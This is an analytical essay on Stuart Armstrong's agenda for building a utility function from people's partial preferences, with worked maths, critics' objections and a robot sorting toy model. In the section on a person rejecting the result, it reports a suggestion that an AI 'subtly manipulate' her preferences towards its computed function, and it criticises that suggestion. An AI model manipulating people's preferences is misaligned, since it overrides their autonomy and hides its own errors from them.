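Three smiles are better than two if nothing else differs. The ordering doesn't rank three smiles during a famine against two in a time of plenty, because the person didn't compare those situations.

Preorders are more general than Armstrong needed because they allow loops. His example is someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast. If each city is at least as nice as the one before, all the way round, the second condition makes them all equally nice, which isn't what the person thinks. Armstrong expected loops within a single mental model to be rare. The stamp collector's circle is different, because it can consist of three separate partial preferences, none of them circular, which conflict only when somebody combines them.

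In September 2019, Armstrong tried again with *Toy model piece #4*, which represents a partial preference as a rule, l, that makes one change to a world, such as removing one person or replacing a chocolate ice cream with a kick in the groin. The preference is that x is better than l(x) for every world x to which the rule applies. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a chain of worlds, each worse than the last, so it can express "more people is better" without the full generality of a preorder. It also avoids having to divide every world into the same foreground and background, which is difficult because a hundred billion billion people might fit into a civilisation that spans the stars, but not into an idyllic village.

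A reader asked how this version could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since the rule can turn a world with an apple into only one other world. Treating it as two preferences solves the problem but splits what may be a single thought. Armstrong had already written of the preorder version that the right form was an empirical question that would depend on how people actually model things, but he didn't base any of his three definitions on such evidence.

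### Short questions

At any moment a person has perhaps one of these models in mind and a few more in the background. Observing her for slightly longer would reveal others, but far too few to describe her values. Asking her a question makes her build a model, but the question may also create a preference she didn't have. Armstrong thinks longer questioning can produce more extreme preferences. An AI might also use its questions to manipulate her, although he believes designers can remove its incentive.

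Armstrong defines a person's basic preferences at a given time as the ones that *one-step hypotheticals* would draw out. These are short imagined cases that change her present state of mind as little as possible. "Would you like this yoghurt better with less sugar?" is an example, but a month of seminars on the ethics of pleasure would change her thinking too much to count. The definition covers the answers she *would* give, including to questions nobody ever asks her. Armstrong expects there to be millions of these answers, so a machine would have to predict nearly all of them.

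Conditional preferences could reintroduce the influence of long persuasion. "I want to eat something different from what I've eaten this week" is harmless, but "If I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it" is riskier, because a clever speaker with enough time can make many arguments convincing. Armstrong accepts conditional preferences only if a short stream of information could meet the condition. He would also give them more weight when they fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be.

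A short question can set off a long train of thought. Armstrong asks himself whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, if there is a 10% chance that all ten would die. He doubts that the relic is genuine, but it is an important medieval object that millions of people would value. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as about as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks, but they are probably young and have many years to lose. He decides that they shouldn't go in, though he would change his mind if the danger were smaller or the relic more valuable.

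This answer is *composite*, and Armstrong doesn't count it as a partial preference because no single mental model contains it. He does count its pieces, such as his concern for medieval objects and for the firefighters' remaining years. The reasoning that selected and connected those pieces counts as a meta-preference, a preference about how to combine preferences. Someone who immediately answered that no mere object is worth a life would be expressing a *simple* preference.

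This seems backwards in one respect, because many people would say that a conclusion they had thought through was more truly theirs than the reactions that went into it. On Armstrong's account, the machine has to reconstruct the conclusion from those reactions, and it may get a different answer if it has misjudged how the person reasons.

One-step hypotheticals can also describe very strange situations, such as heaven and hell, or a world where plants are conscious. Armstrong would generally give the answers less weight, because the person has no experience of such situations and her concepts may not apply to them. A conscious plant, for instance, might not be a plant in the usual sense. Her model may also be factually wrong. For example, people often imagine that achieving a goal will bring lasting satisfaction, when they would actually get used to it. Armstrong also suggests a small penalty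 for ambiguous extreme situations, so that the AI tends to avoid them.

This rule needs exceptions. To keep the final utility function away from disaster, Armstrong relies on people's strong preference against killing everyone. But everyone dying is about as far from ordinary experience as a situation can be, so a machine that discounted every preference about extremes would discount that one too.

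### Working out what a thought is about

To use the thought "I wish I was rich", a machine has to find which patterns of neurons represent "I" and "rich". Philosophers call working out what an internal symbol refers to in the world the problem of *symbol grounding*. Armstrong treats it as a practical matter of prediction. If some pattern in the shopper's brain reliably appears when there is sugar in front of her and not otherwise, that pattern is a good candidate for her concept of sugar.

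Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, compares the task to reading an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. The encyclopaedia is useless by itself, but a short text in both Linear A and English would let a reader decipher all of it. A short text is enough because the encyclopaedia's author and its reader live in the same world and have concepts for much the same things. A book of random symbols would need a key long enough to contain all the information itself.

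The relations between symbols are also evidence about what they mean. Suppose an observer suspects that a speaker's word "snark" means fur, and that her word "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If she always expects snark where there is gavagai, then "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. No single clue is decisive, and the observer also has to judge when the speaker is reliable. The observer can reasonably trust her count of the people in a room if she is in the room, but not if she is somewhere else.

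In everyday life the observer needn't identify a concept exactly. Each concept has what Armstrong calls a *web of connotations*, the other concepts that tend to go with it in normal experience. As long as they do go together, it makes little difference which of them the person has in mind. When they no longer do, the connotations can preserve part of the preference. A preference for "natural" products might make no sense in a world full of new materials and foods, but "natural" also suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and a machine could still look for those qualities. Similarly, some people who object to genetic modification would accept the same crop if farmers had bred it selectively. Others wouldn't, because they worry about this kind of optimisation rather than a particular technique.

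*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. Connotations partly answer this objection, since they recover some of what a word like "natural" means to the person who uses it. But someone still has to decide how much of her preference to attribute to each connotation, and she may never have thought about it.

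Correlation can also mislead, because a brain has so many possible states that a determined search would find some combination that matched last month's share prices. Armstrong calls this "symbol grounding overfitting" and warns against choosing internal variables that are too complicated or too specific.

One of his own examples raises a further difficulty. Imagine someone who feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer could treat that combination as her concept of cold and use it to predict the temperature accurately, although she has no such concept. This is harmless if the observer only wants to know the temperature. But an observer looking for her preferences might conclude that she wants to be warm, when she actually minds the fear. Armstrong replies that people build many of their concepts out of words they share, and have to understand each other quickly when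 someone shouts about a tiger, so their meanings converge, at least in typical situations. A machine could therefore probably ground the shopper's concept of sugar, but this convergence helps less with concepts that people rarely discuss or situations they have never met.

### Values that refer to a person's own model of the world

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because the models show what they want. This also creates a difficulty, which John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, named the *pointers problem* in 2020. People care about things in their own models of the world, including things they infer but never observe directly. A machine with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them. For example, a widower may want his wife's spirit to be at peace. If there are no spirits, a machine could not learn from any measurement whether he has got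 what he wants.

A critic in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants* had raised much the same point with Armstrong. If an AI copies someone's mental models, it also copies her mistakes. If her ideas about engineering would prevent her from inventing nanotechnology, for example, the AI couldn't invent it either. If the AI uses better models, it needs some way to translate values about her models into values about its own.

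Armstrong answered with the example of a person who thinks "if someone is drowning, I should help them". "Someone", "drowning" and "help" refer to complicated categories with clear central cases and unclear borderline ones. The AI can treat the preference as strong in the central cases and weaker as cases become less clear, where meta-preferences matter more. He expects the thought to divide further into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit for helping". The AI should therefore help the person rescue the swimmer if it can, and otherwise rescue the swimmer itself, using nanotechnology if necessary.

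The reply works for drowning because a better model of the world will still contain people and water. It's less clear how the reply helps the widower. Connotations might connect his wish to things that do exist, such as his memories or the way his family speaks of his wife, but he could reasonably object that he meant something else.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher broadly sympathetic to the agenda, raises a related worry in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Human values involve concepts more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Training an AI only to predict people pushes it to model them in finer detail, and it may lose the concepts those people care about. When someone says she wants to stay healthy, she isn't specifying the state of each organ. With current technology, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's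 organs as they are might lead to the same treatment. With much better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse.

A reader objected that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers manage to learn the values of foreigners. Steiner accepted the implication, and he thinks that people who agree on all the everyday cases can end up very far apart on unfamiliar ones. The reader also suggested that an AI could find cases where plausible interpretations disagree and ask people about those. That is a sensible way to settle whether a shopper's "healthy" includes artificial organs. Steiner doubts it would be enough for larger questions, because people give careless and contradictory answers about situations far from their experience. Armstrong discounts such answers for similar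 reasons, so he can't rely on them heavily to settle what a concept means in those situations.

Another reader of the agenda valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences to all situations. The reader couldn't see how it would do so here, and thought it might be better to understand how people do philosophy and teach that to an AI. Armstrong replied that the question belonged under symbol grounding, and agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all".

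Deferring the question to another part of the agenda leaves it unanswered. In ordinary life, consciousness goes with being awake, having a brain and crying out when hurt. When some of these are present without the others, the correlations can't show which of them, if any, the reader cared about. The answer may depend on an undiscovered fact about consciousness, or there may be a gap in the reader's values. A machine would have to determine which before it could fill the gap.

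### Whether the preferences are there to find

The same critic argued that looking for partial preferences doesn't escape the impossibility theorem, because if nobody can identify a person's preferences, there is no reason to think anyone can identify her preferences of the moment. Armstrong replied that the theorem applies to behaviour, whereas his definition depends on the process that produces it. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different preferences, as the two Alices do.

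That answers the theorem, but the critic also pointed out that someone has to decide which of the models in a person's head express her own preferences. When the shopper imagines what her husband would like for dinner, her brain models his likes and dislikes. A machine that took those for her own preferences would make a serious mistake, and avoiding it requires a theory of how brains represent other people.

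It is also unclear whether anyone could collect the data. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggested that brain scans could be the human equivalent of having the program laid out, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect this to be possible within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience, and that for the moment it was mostly at the science-fiction end of the possibilities. He thought the definition would still be useful with cruder methods because it can indicate when a method will fail, such as when people are likely to lie. Despite these objections, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other method of value learning.

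Steiner doubted that such methods have a correct answer to find. He argued that humans are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under a simplified description that treats them as agents. In his view, the final utility function exists in the AI's model of the person, not inside the person. Once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. He found this liberating, because the task is then to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed about the finished utility function, and said this was partly why he wrote of synthesising it instead of learning it. He preferred to say that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

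Armstrong and Steiner may disagree more about the partial preferences themselves. Armstrong thinks an investigator can discover how people model situations and what they label as better or worse. Steiner's argument applies here too, because "model" and "label" are also simplified descriptions of neurons. This matters less if different reasonable descriptions of the same brain would yield similar preferences, because a machine could then safely use any of them. Otherwise, the choice of description would partly determine what the person is taken to want.

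Armstrong grants that locating preferences in mental models is a normative assumption, one that "the universe does not compel us" to make. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that a superintelligent AI able to predict people perfectly might still conclude that they are fully rational, and that the AI "would not be wrong".

His critic leaned instead towards assuming that someone's values are roughly what a well-informed observer would take them to be after a great deal of reflection. The critic worried that momentary judgements can rest on bad information or muddled philosophy. Armstrong shared the fear of fixing people's values at their present level, but he was very reluctant to discard any partial preference, even one that the person's meta-preferences would normally overrule. He preferred to keep it with a very low weight, because once a procedure starts discarding preferences,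 "there's no telling where that process might end up".

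## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

Suppose a machine has collected a person's partial preferences, with a weight for each. Armstrong calls the procedure that combines them into one utility function *synthesis*. In his proposal, the machine first groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person hasn't considered. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a fear of violence and theft in general. Without this step, the utility function could agree with every partial preference but give no guidance about anything else.

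The machine then has to weigh the preferences against each other. Armstrong doesn't expect contradictions to be much of an obstacle, because a compromise nearly always exists. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with violent online games. Armstrong needs a rule that finds such compromises.

### Why simple addition fails

Armstrong originally planned to turn each partial preference into a small utility function, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. In *Toy model piece #5*, from September 2019, he explains why this fails. His example is a person with five partial preferences, all of weight 1. Each preference adds half a point to the better outcome, subtracts half a point from the worse one and leaves the rest unchanged.

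| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| A over C | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| B over E | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

A and B tie, although the person preferred A in the only direct comparison between them. B ranks as high as A because she also preferred it to D and E, which she never compared with A. If she also preferred B to a sixth outcome, B would rank above A. The machine could ask her to compare A with D and E, but she may have no single thought that compares them. If she could only answer by combining "A over B" with "B over D", her answer would be composite and wouldn't count as a partial preference.

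Addition also exaggerates the gap between A and C. "A over B" and "B over C" by themselves put A one point above C. Including "A over C" doubles the gap, although the first two preferences already imply that A is preferred to C.

### The energy-minimising rule

Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a target distance. If someone prefers H to G with weight w, then U(H) should exceed U(G) by w. The targets often conflict, so the rule chooses the utility function U that comes closest to meeting them all. When every partial preference compares just two outcomes, it minimises

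the sum, over all partial preferences, of w × (w − (U(H) − U(G)))².

Armstrong calls this quantity the *energy*. Each preference works like a spring with a natural length of w, and the outcomes settle where the springs are least strained. If one preference ranks several outcomes, the rule averages over all its pairs, so the preference doesn't count for more just because it covers more outcomes.

Only differences in utility matter, so we can set B to 0 in the example. D and E appear in one comparison each, so both can sit exactly 1 below B, at −1. The energy from the other three comparisons is

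(1 − A)² + (1 + C)² + (1 − A + C)².

This is smallest when 2A − C = 2 and A − 2C = 2, which gives A = ⅔ and C = −⅔. A is now above B, as it should be. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by "A over B" and "B over C" together and the gap of 1 implied by "A over C". The rule also ranks C above D and E, although the person never compared them.

The rule can also handle circular preferences. The stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three gaps in value must add up to 0 because the circle ends at the stamp where it started, but with equal weights of 1 the targets add up to 3. The rule spreads the shortfall evenly, which makes every gap 0. A machine acting for her would treat the stamps as equally good and wouldn't pay ten cents for any of the swaps.

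When the weights differ, the rule overrides the weakest preference. Suppose the shopper prefers fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to biscuits, each with weight 2, but prefers biscuits to fruit with weight 1. The rule gives fruit ¾, yoghurt 0 and biscuits −¾. Fruit still ranks above biscuits, but her preference for biscuits over fruit reduces the gap between them from 4 units to 1½.

### Outcomes that no comparison connects

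Armstrong calls two outcomes *linked* if a chain of comparisons connects them, regardless of which outcome is preferred in each comparison. Within a linked class, fixing the utility of one outcome determines the utilities of all the others. *Toy model piece #1* gives a rough argument for this, using an earlier version of the rule. Any change to the best solution adds energy unless it preserves the difference in utility between every compared pair, so all the utilities in the class have to change by the same amount.

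The preferences don't determine how one class compares with another. If the person's only preferences were "A over C" and "B over D", there would be three classes: A with C, B with D, and E alone. Armstrong gives every class the same average utility, so A and B get ½, C and D get −½, and E gets 0. When a reader asked why, Armstrong replied that there was no information to distinguish the classes, and that he was also thinking of what happens when someone adds this function to another that does distinguish them.

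Not knowing how two classes compare is different from knowing that they are equally good. Suppose someone prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla and a mild burn to a severe one, both with weight 1, and the machine has no other information about her. Giving both classes the same average utility puts the mild burn level with strawberry ice cream and above vanilla. A real person would rather have any ice cream than a burn, and a single comparison between the two would link the classes. Armstrong's millions of one-step hypotheticals should therefore leave few such gaps in everyday life. Gaps are more likely in unfamiliar situations, where one unreliable answer could determine the position of a whole class. They give some strange utilities even to Armstrong's robot, which only sorts objects into bins.

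The rule can also give the machine a preference that the person doesn't have. Terzopoulou and Endriss's *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* describes someone who prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends. She can't rank the New York Times against Gmail because she uses them for different purposes. With weights of 1, Armstrong's rule would put the New York Times 2 units above Gmail. Treating Facebook for news and Facebook for friends as separate outcomes would break the chain, but the rule would then give the two pairs the same average utility, which would still put the New York Times 1 unit above Gmail.

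### Measuring the inconsistency left over

Armstrong's rule is a case of weighted least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points. Here the method fits utilities to a graph, in which each outcome is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, had already developed a very similar method, later named HodgeRank, for ranking things such as films from incomplete ratings. It chooses a score s for each item to minimise

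the sum, over all compared pairs, of wᵢⱼ × (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)².

Here Yᵢⱼ is how strongly people prefer item j to item i on average, and wᵢⱼ is the number of people who compared them. HodgeRank therefore uses separate numbers for the strength of a preference and how much the comparison should count, whereas Armstrong uses one weight for both. He argues that people with a weak preference generally don't much mind if the order comes out wrong.

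That is plausible, but a comparison's weight should also depend on how reliable it is. The shopper is certain that she would rather pay 99p than £1 for the same yoghurt, though the difference hardly matters to her. She may also think that moving abroad would transform her life, but give a different answer next week. Armstrong's rule would give her preference about moving far more influence unless something else reduced its weight.

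HodgeRank also helps explain why simple addition failed. When every voter has compared every pair, HodgeRank produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its wins and losses. Adding up normalised preferences is a kind of Borda count. Addition would have worked in Armstrong's example if the person had compared every pair equally often, but B appears in four comparisons and A in only two.

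Jiang and colleagues also measure the inconsistency that remains after finding the best scores, and call this measure a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Their *cyclicity ratio* is the share of the weighted sum of squared preferences that no set of scores can explain. In Armstrong's five-comparison example it is 1/15, or about 7%. The preferences there don't form a circle, but the ratio is not zero because "A over C" is weaker than the other preferences imply. The ratio is about 74% for the shopper's fruit, yoghurt and biscuits, and 100% for the stamps.

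A utility function alone doesn't contain this information, so it gives the stamp collector the same flat ranking as someone with no interest in stamps. Armstrong's minimum energy is the same leftover quantity before it is divided by the total, so his method could easily report it. A machine could then be more cautious about acting on a ranking like the shopper's, where most of the evidence conflicts.

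HodgeRank also separates inconsistency in circles of three items from inconsistency in longer circles that don't break down into threes. If nearly all of it is in circles of three, the broad ranking is still reliable, but the order of closely ranked items isn't. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

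Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Netflix ratings of six films. In two circles of three films, the average circular effect was about four times the difference in score between *Witness* and *October Sky*. Two versions of the method put *Witness* ahead and another put *October Sky* ahead, so the order of those two films wasn't reliable. They don't regard such circles as mere noise. When the circular part is large, they see no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the circles.

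### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's proposal, the machine combines these by the standard method, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose the shopper wishes, with weight 1, that she didn't prefer biscuits to fruit. In the version of the rule that Armstrong uses for his robot, this wish cancels a preference of weight 1. Her preferences then no longer form a circle, and fruit rises to the full 4 units above biscuits.

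If she preferred biscuits with weight 5, the same wish would only reduce that weight to 4. Armstrong intends this because he doesn't want higher-level preferences to win automatically. For example, a vague desire to live by some formal standard shouldn't overrule a strong love for a particular person.

Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more. The machine would combine these meta-preferences first, again by the standard method, and use the result to modify the method before applying it to everything else. Armstrong allows "simple preferences should get extra weight", which affects the process, but not "the final utility function should be simple", which constrains the result.

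He insists on a fixed starting method because some preferences would otherwise strengthen or weaken themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a rule that favoured simplicity would strengthen it. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so acting on it by favouring complexity could weaken it.

These rules work only if the preferences can be ordered so that each refers only to those below it. "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" doesn't fit such an order because it applies to itself. Armstrong thinks researchers can probably solve the strictly logical paradoxes using theories of logical uncertainty, but he leaves the problem of self-referring preferences unsolved.

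*Identity preferences* may need a different rule. Armstrong wants to understand how black holes work, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world. If a machine simply added everything up, it might sacrifice something central to who a person is for a large enough gain elsewhere. He therefore suggests a *smoothed minimum*, which depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst:

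−(1/λ) × ln(e^(−λx) + e^(−λy)),

where x and y are how well two preferences are satisfied and a larger λ brings the result closer to the strict minimum. Suppose a woman wants to be both a good mother and a good doctor. One possible life scores 5 on each, and another scores 2 as a mother and 10 as a doctor. Addition favours the second life by 12 to 10. With λ = 1, the smoothed minimum favours the first by about 4.3 to 2.0.

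This rule depends on where each scale has its zero point, which Armstrong suggests setting at the person's idea of the status quo. Adding 4 points to every score on the motherhood scale would not change how a sum ranks the two lives, but it would reverse their ranking under this rule. Armstrong uses such shifts, instead of changes in weight, to make an identity preference more or less important. He is also unsure whether the machine should ever reduce an identity preference's importance to zero, even if the person disowns it.

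Armstrong suspects that most people's preferences resemble smoothed minimums. He thinks people would find it terrible to lose a third of their lifespan, or to live under a totalitarian government, even if they were compensated with other gains. One reader said this wasn't true of him, and Armstrong replied that the reader might not be typical. Armstrong ultimately wants each person's trade-offs to determine which rule applies.

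### When the person rejects the answer

A common self-referring preference is the wish not to have one's values dictated. If a machine tells someone "this is what you really prefer", she is quite likely to reject the answer, whatever it is. In effect, she has a preference against any utility function a machine computes for her. She may object more to how she received the answer than to its content, which Armstrong compares to caring about how one wins a game as well as whether one wins.

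He suggests that the machine produce a first version of the function and refine it as it talks with her. He also suggests that, if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change the function and learn from the results. If she found out about the manipulation, she might rebel more and trust the machine less.

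The reader's suggestion is better. The shopper might object just to be contrary, but her objection might also be the only sign that the machine has missed something. If it tells her that she really wants biscuits twice a week, and she says no, it may have underestimated how much she wants to change. Persuading her to agree would hide the mistake. Manipulating her would also defeat the purpose of using one-step hypotheticals.

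### Safeguards against disaster

Combining partial preferences could produce a terrible result if the method is badly chosen or if preferences are extended wrongly to new cases. Armstrong's main safeguard is to include everything the person cares about, so that strong preferences, such as not wanting to kill everyone, can push the result away from disaster.

Some fears don't fit this format, such as the fear of a future that looks wonderful but is actually terrible. Armstrong suggests that designers keep a short list of such concerns and check the finished function against them, either themselves or with an AI's help. He also suggests testing the synthesis in complicated toy environments where the designers know what to expect.

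He aims for an adequate result instead of the best possible one, because optimising hard for a goal that leaves something out tends to sacrifice whatever is missing. He also expects the future to contain vast resources. Most preferences weaken once they are partly satisfied, so those resources could satisfy nearly all of them to a considerable degree.

No machine could carry out the full synthesis exactly. Armstrong argues that a rough approximation would still avoid the worst outcomes, because a very intelligent AI would recognise any failure obvious to people. For example, it would know that people don't want it to abolish human relationships just because they can be painful. A reader pointed out that if a separate algorithm produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence does not guarantee that the function is good. Armstrong replied that the AI would be approximating an ideal synthesis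 that its designers had already defined. His argument therefore depends on this ideal capturing what people care about, and he accepted that this needed more research.

Even a perfect synthesis would protect only what the person herself values. It would correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, but if she were cruel or bigoted, her utility function would include those preferences too. Armstrong's agenda doesn't cover combining different people's utility functions, though he suggests first removing preferences for other people to suffer. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that how much weight to give someone who compares only a few options depends on the principle of fairness used.

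### Whether there should be a single utility function

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function because a goal in this form can be transferred from one agent or situation to another. He also thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preference. He expects that people will soon be able to modify themselves and that their values will then become stable. He argues that it would be better to start from an adequate utility function than to let inconsistent preferences drift until they happen to become consistent.

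Stability also has drawbacks. Some people see moral growth as part of who they are, and Armstrong concedes that a fixed function leaves little room for it. A reader worried that the procedure would lock in people's values before anyone knew whether there was an objective moral truth. Armstrong said he would defer to a specific moral theory if there were compelling reasons to, but thought this very unlikely.

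*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges the assumption that a rational agent needs a utility function. Its example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equal, adding £100 to one option would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*. A utility function can't represent it, because it must rank one country above the other or assign them equal utility.

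The usual argument against gaps is that they let other people exploit her. Suppose she plans to stay with the £100. Since she has no preference between that and moving, she might agree to move, and then for the same reason agree to stay without the £100, which is worse than what she started with. But Elliott Thornley, a philosopher the paper cites, pointed out that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may agree to move, but she will then refuse to stay without the £100.

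If that is right, Armstrong's argument from stability gives a good reason to remove circles but much less reason to fill gaps. The stamp collector loses money every time she goes round her circle, whereas someone can have gaps and not be exploited. Thornley's rule does require them to remember what they have turned down, though, so their past choices partly take the place of a ranking.

The paper also warns that a machine that ranks everything might steer people towards the career or form of society it ranks highest, when they had no preference between the options. It proposes a model of human decisions in which people evaluate options by separate values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. This is fairly close to Armstrong's procedure, except that the weighing may leave some options unranked. The paper accepts that utility functions are useful because they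 are compact, and that people are usually willing to trade their values off within a single task. A single function may therefore be adequate for a machine that only does the shopping, but it is harder to justify for one that would influence which country someone lives in.

### Using a set of utility functions

In the 1960s Robert Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can match all the preferences of a person whose preferences are incomplete. But the function also ranks pairs of options that she doesn't, so nobody could tell from it which rankings were hers. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that a *set* of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly, if the preferences meet the usual conditions for gambles apart from completeness. The person prefers one option to another only when every function in the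 set agrees.

Suppose the woman choosing a country has two functions, one that mostly reflects political freedom and one that mostly reflects security.

| | Freedom function | Security function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 3 |
| Stay with an extra £100 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Move | 2 | 8 |

Both functions rank staying with the £100 above staying without it, so she prefers it too. They rank moving and staying in opposite orders, with or without the £100, so she has no preference between them. Merging the functions would give her one, but which option she preferred would depend on the weights. Staying wins by 6 to 5 if the functions are weighted equally, but moving wins by 6 to 5 if security counts twice as much.

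A set of functions would also solve the problem of the burn and the ice cream. The machine could keep one function for every possible distance between the two classes, instead of giving them the same average. All the functions would rank a mild burn above a severe one, but their rankings of burns against ice cream would differ, which would show that the machine had to ask about that comparison.

But a set of utility functions gives less guidance than a single one. Each added function can only remove rankings, so a large enough set might leave almost none. The machine must still act or wait, and its default could affect the person's life as much as a ranking would. Armstrong's approach at least produces an answer whenever one is needed.

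The two approaches can be combined. Armstrong's synthesis involves several arbitrary choices, such as where to put unlinked classes and when to use a smoothed minimum, and he hopes they don't matter much. A machine could run the synthesis with many versions of these choices and keep all the resulting functions. It could act when the functions agreed and leave the decision to the person when they didn't, since the ranking would then depend more on the designers' choices than on anything she had thought.

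## A toy model worked through: the robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

In autumn 2019 Armstrong applied the whole procedure to one invented case. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot with muddled preferences and works out a utility function for it, step by step. He wanted readers to be able to object to particular steps, and he wanted to see where his agenda worked and where it didn't.

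### The factory and the robot

The robot's job comes from *Disguised Queries*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI. In the essay, a new factory worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called *bleggs* and one for red cubes called *rubes*. Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

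Bleggs and rubes both contain useful metals. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, but the rest contain palladium, as rubes do. A worker who found one of these exceptions would put it in the rube bin but should still expect it to glow in the dark, because nearly all bleggs do. Yudkowsky argues that "Is this a blegg?" can stand for different questions, and the right answer depends on why someone is asking.

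Armstrong kept the objects but dropped the metals, so his robot has no further reason for sorting. It works in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins, though it needs only two for ordinary bleggs and rubes. At each of 1,000 time steps, the belt carries its objects one square to the right, and anything that goes off the end leaves the room forever. The robot can move one square, pick up an object next to it if it isn't already carrying one, or put an object down. It crushes any object it walks onto.

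Armstrong imagines that somebody trained the robot sloppily, leaving it with many small models that don't quite agree. Each of its partial preferences compares two places where one object could be, with everything else the same.

| The robot prefers | Weight for a rube | Weight for a blegg |
|---|---|---|
| the right bin to the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| the right bin to the floor | 12 | 9 |
| the floor to the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
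| the floor to the belt | 2 | none |

The robot cares less about bleggs, so each of their weights is 3 lower. That would make the last one −1, but weights can't be negative, so the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt. It also dislikes it when an object on the belt moves a square to the right, including out of the room. This preference has weight 1 for both kinds of object.

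Each weight is an average with a standard deviation, because the strength of the robot's answer varies when the imagined investigator phrases the same comparison in many different ways. The robot works out most other comparisons from these ones. To decide whether a rube is better in its bin or on the belt, for example, it compares the bin with the floor and then the floor with the belt. That answer is composite, so it doesn't count as another partial preference.

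### The first synthesis

The robot's preferences about rubes contradict each other. When it compares the bins directly, the right one is better by 20, but when it compares each bin with the floor, the right one is better by 12 + 12 = 24.

To apply the energy-minimising rule, set the utility of a rube on the floor to 0. The two comparisons with the floor have the same weight, so the bins end up equally far from it, with the right bin at x and the wrong bin at −x. If W is the weight of the bin-to-bin comparison and w is the weight of each comparison with the floor, the energy is

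W(W − 2x)² + 2w(w − x)².

This is smallest when

x = (W² + w²) / (2W + w).

For rubes, x = (400 + 144) / (40 + 12) = 10.46. For bleggs, x = (289 + 81) / (34 + 9) = 8.60. The robot therefore gains 10.46 by moving a rube from the floor to its proper bin and loses 10.46 by putting it in the wrong one. For a blegg, the gain or loss is 8.60.

The gap between the bins is now 20.92 for a rube, which lies between the robot's two estimates of 20 and 24. It is much closer to 20 because the direct comparison has more weight and because the two comparisons with the floor share the remaining error. Armstrong's earlier rule, which added up weighted preferences, would have put the bins at 16 and −16, a gap of 32, which is far more than either estimate.

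The contradiction is mild, however. By Jiang and colleagues' measure, the inconsistency in the robot's preferences about rubes on the floor and in the bins is 0.6%, against about 74% for the shopper's preferences about fruit, yoghurt and biscuits. The example shows how to calculate the rule's result, but it hardly tests whether that result is sensible when someone's preferences conflict strongly.

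### What goes wrong on the belt

The belt has four squares, and leaving the room counts as a fifth position. For a rube, the preference for the floor over the belt connects these positions to the rest of the room. In Armstrong's figures, the robot scores 4.44 lower when a rube leaves the room than when the rube is on the floor. The exact number depends on how the rule averages over the squares each preference covers.

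The robot has no preference that compares a blegg on the belt with a blegg on the floor. Its only relevant preference is that each step to the right is worse by 1, which determines the spacing of the five positions but not their level. Armstrong's equal-average default centres their values on 0, so they run +2, +1, 0, −1, −2.

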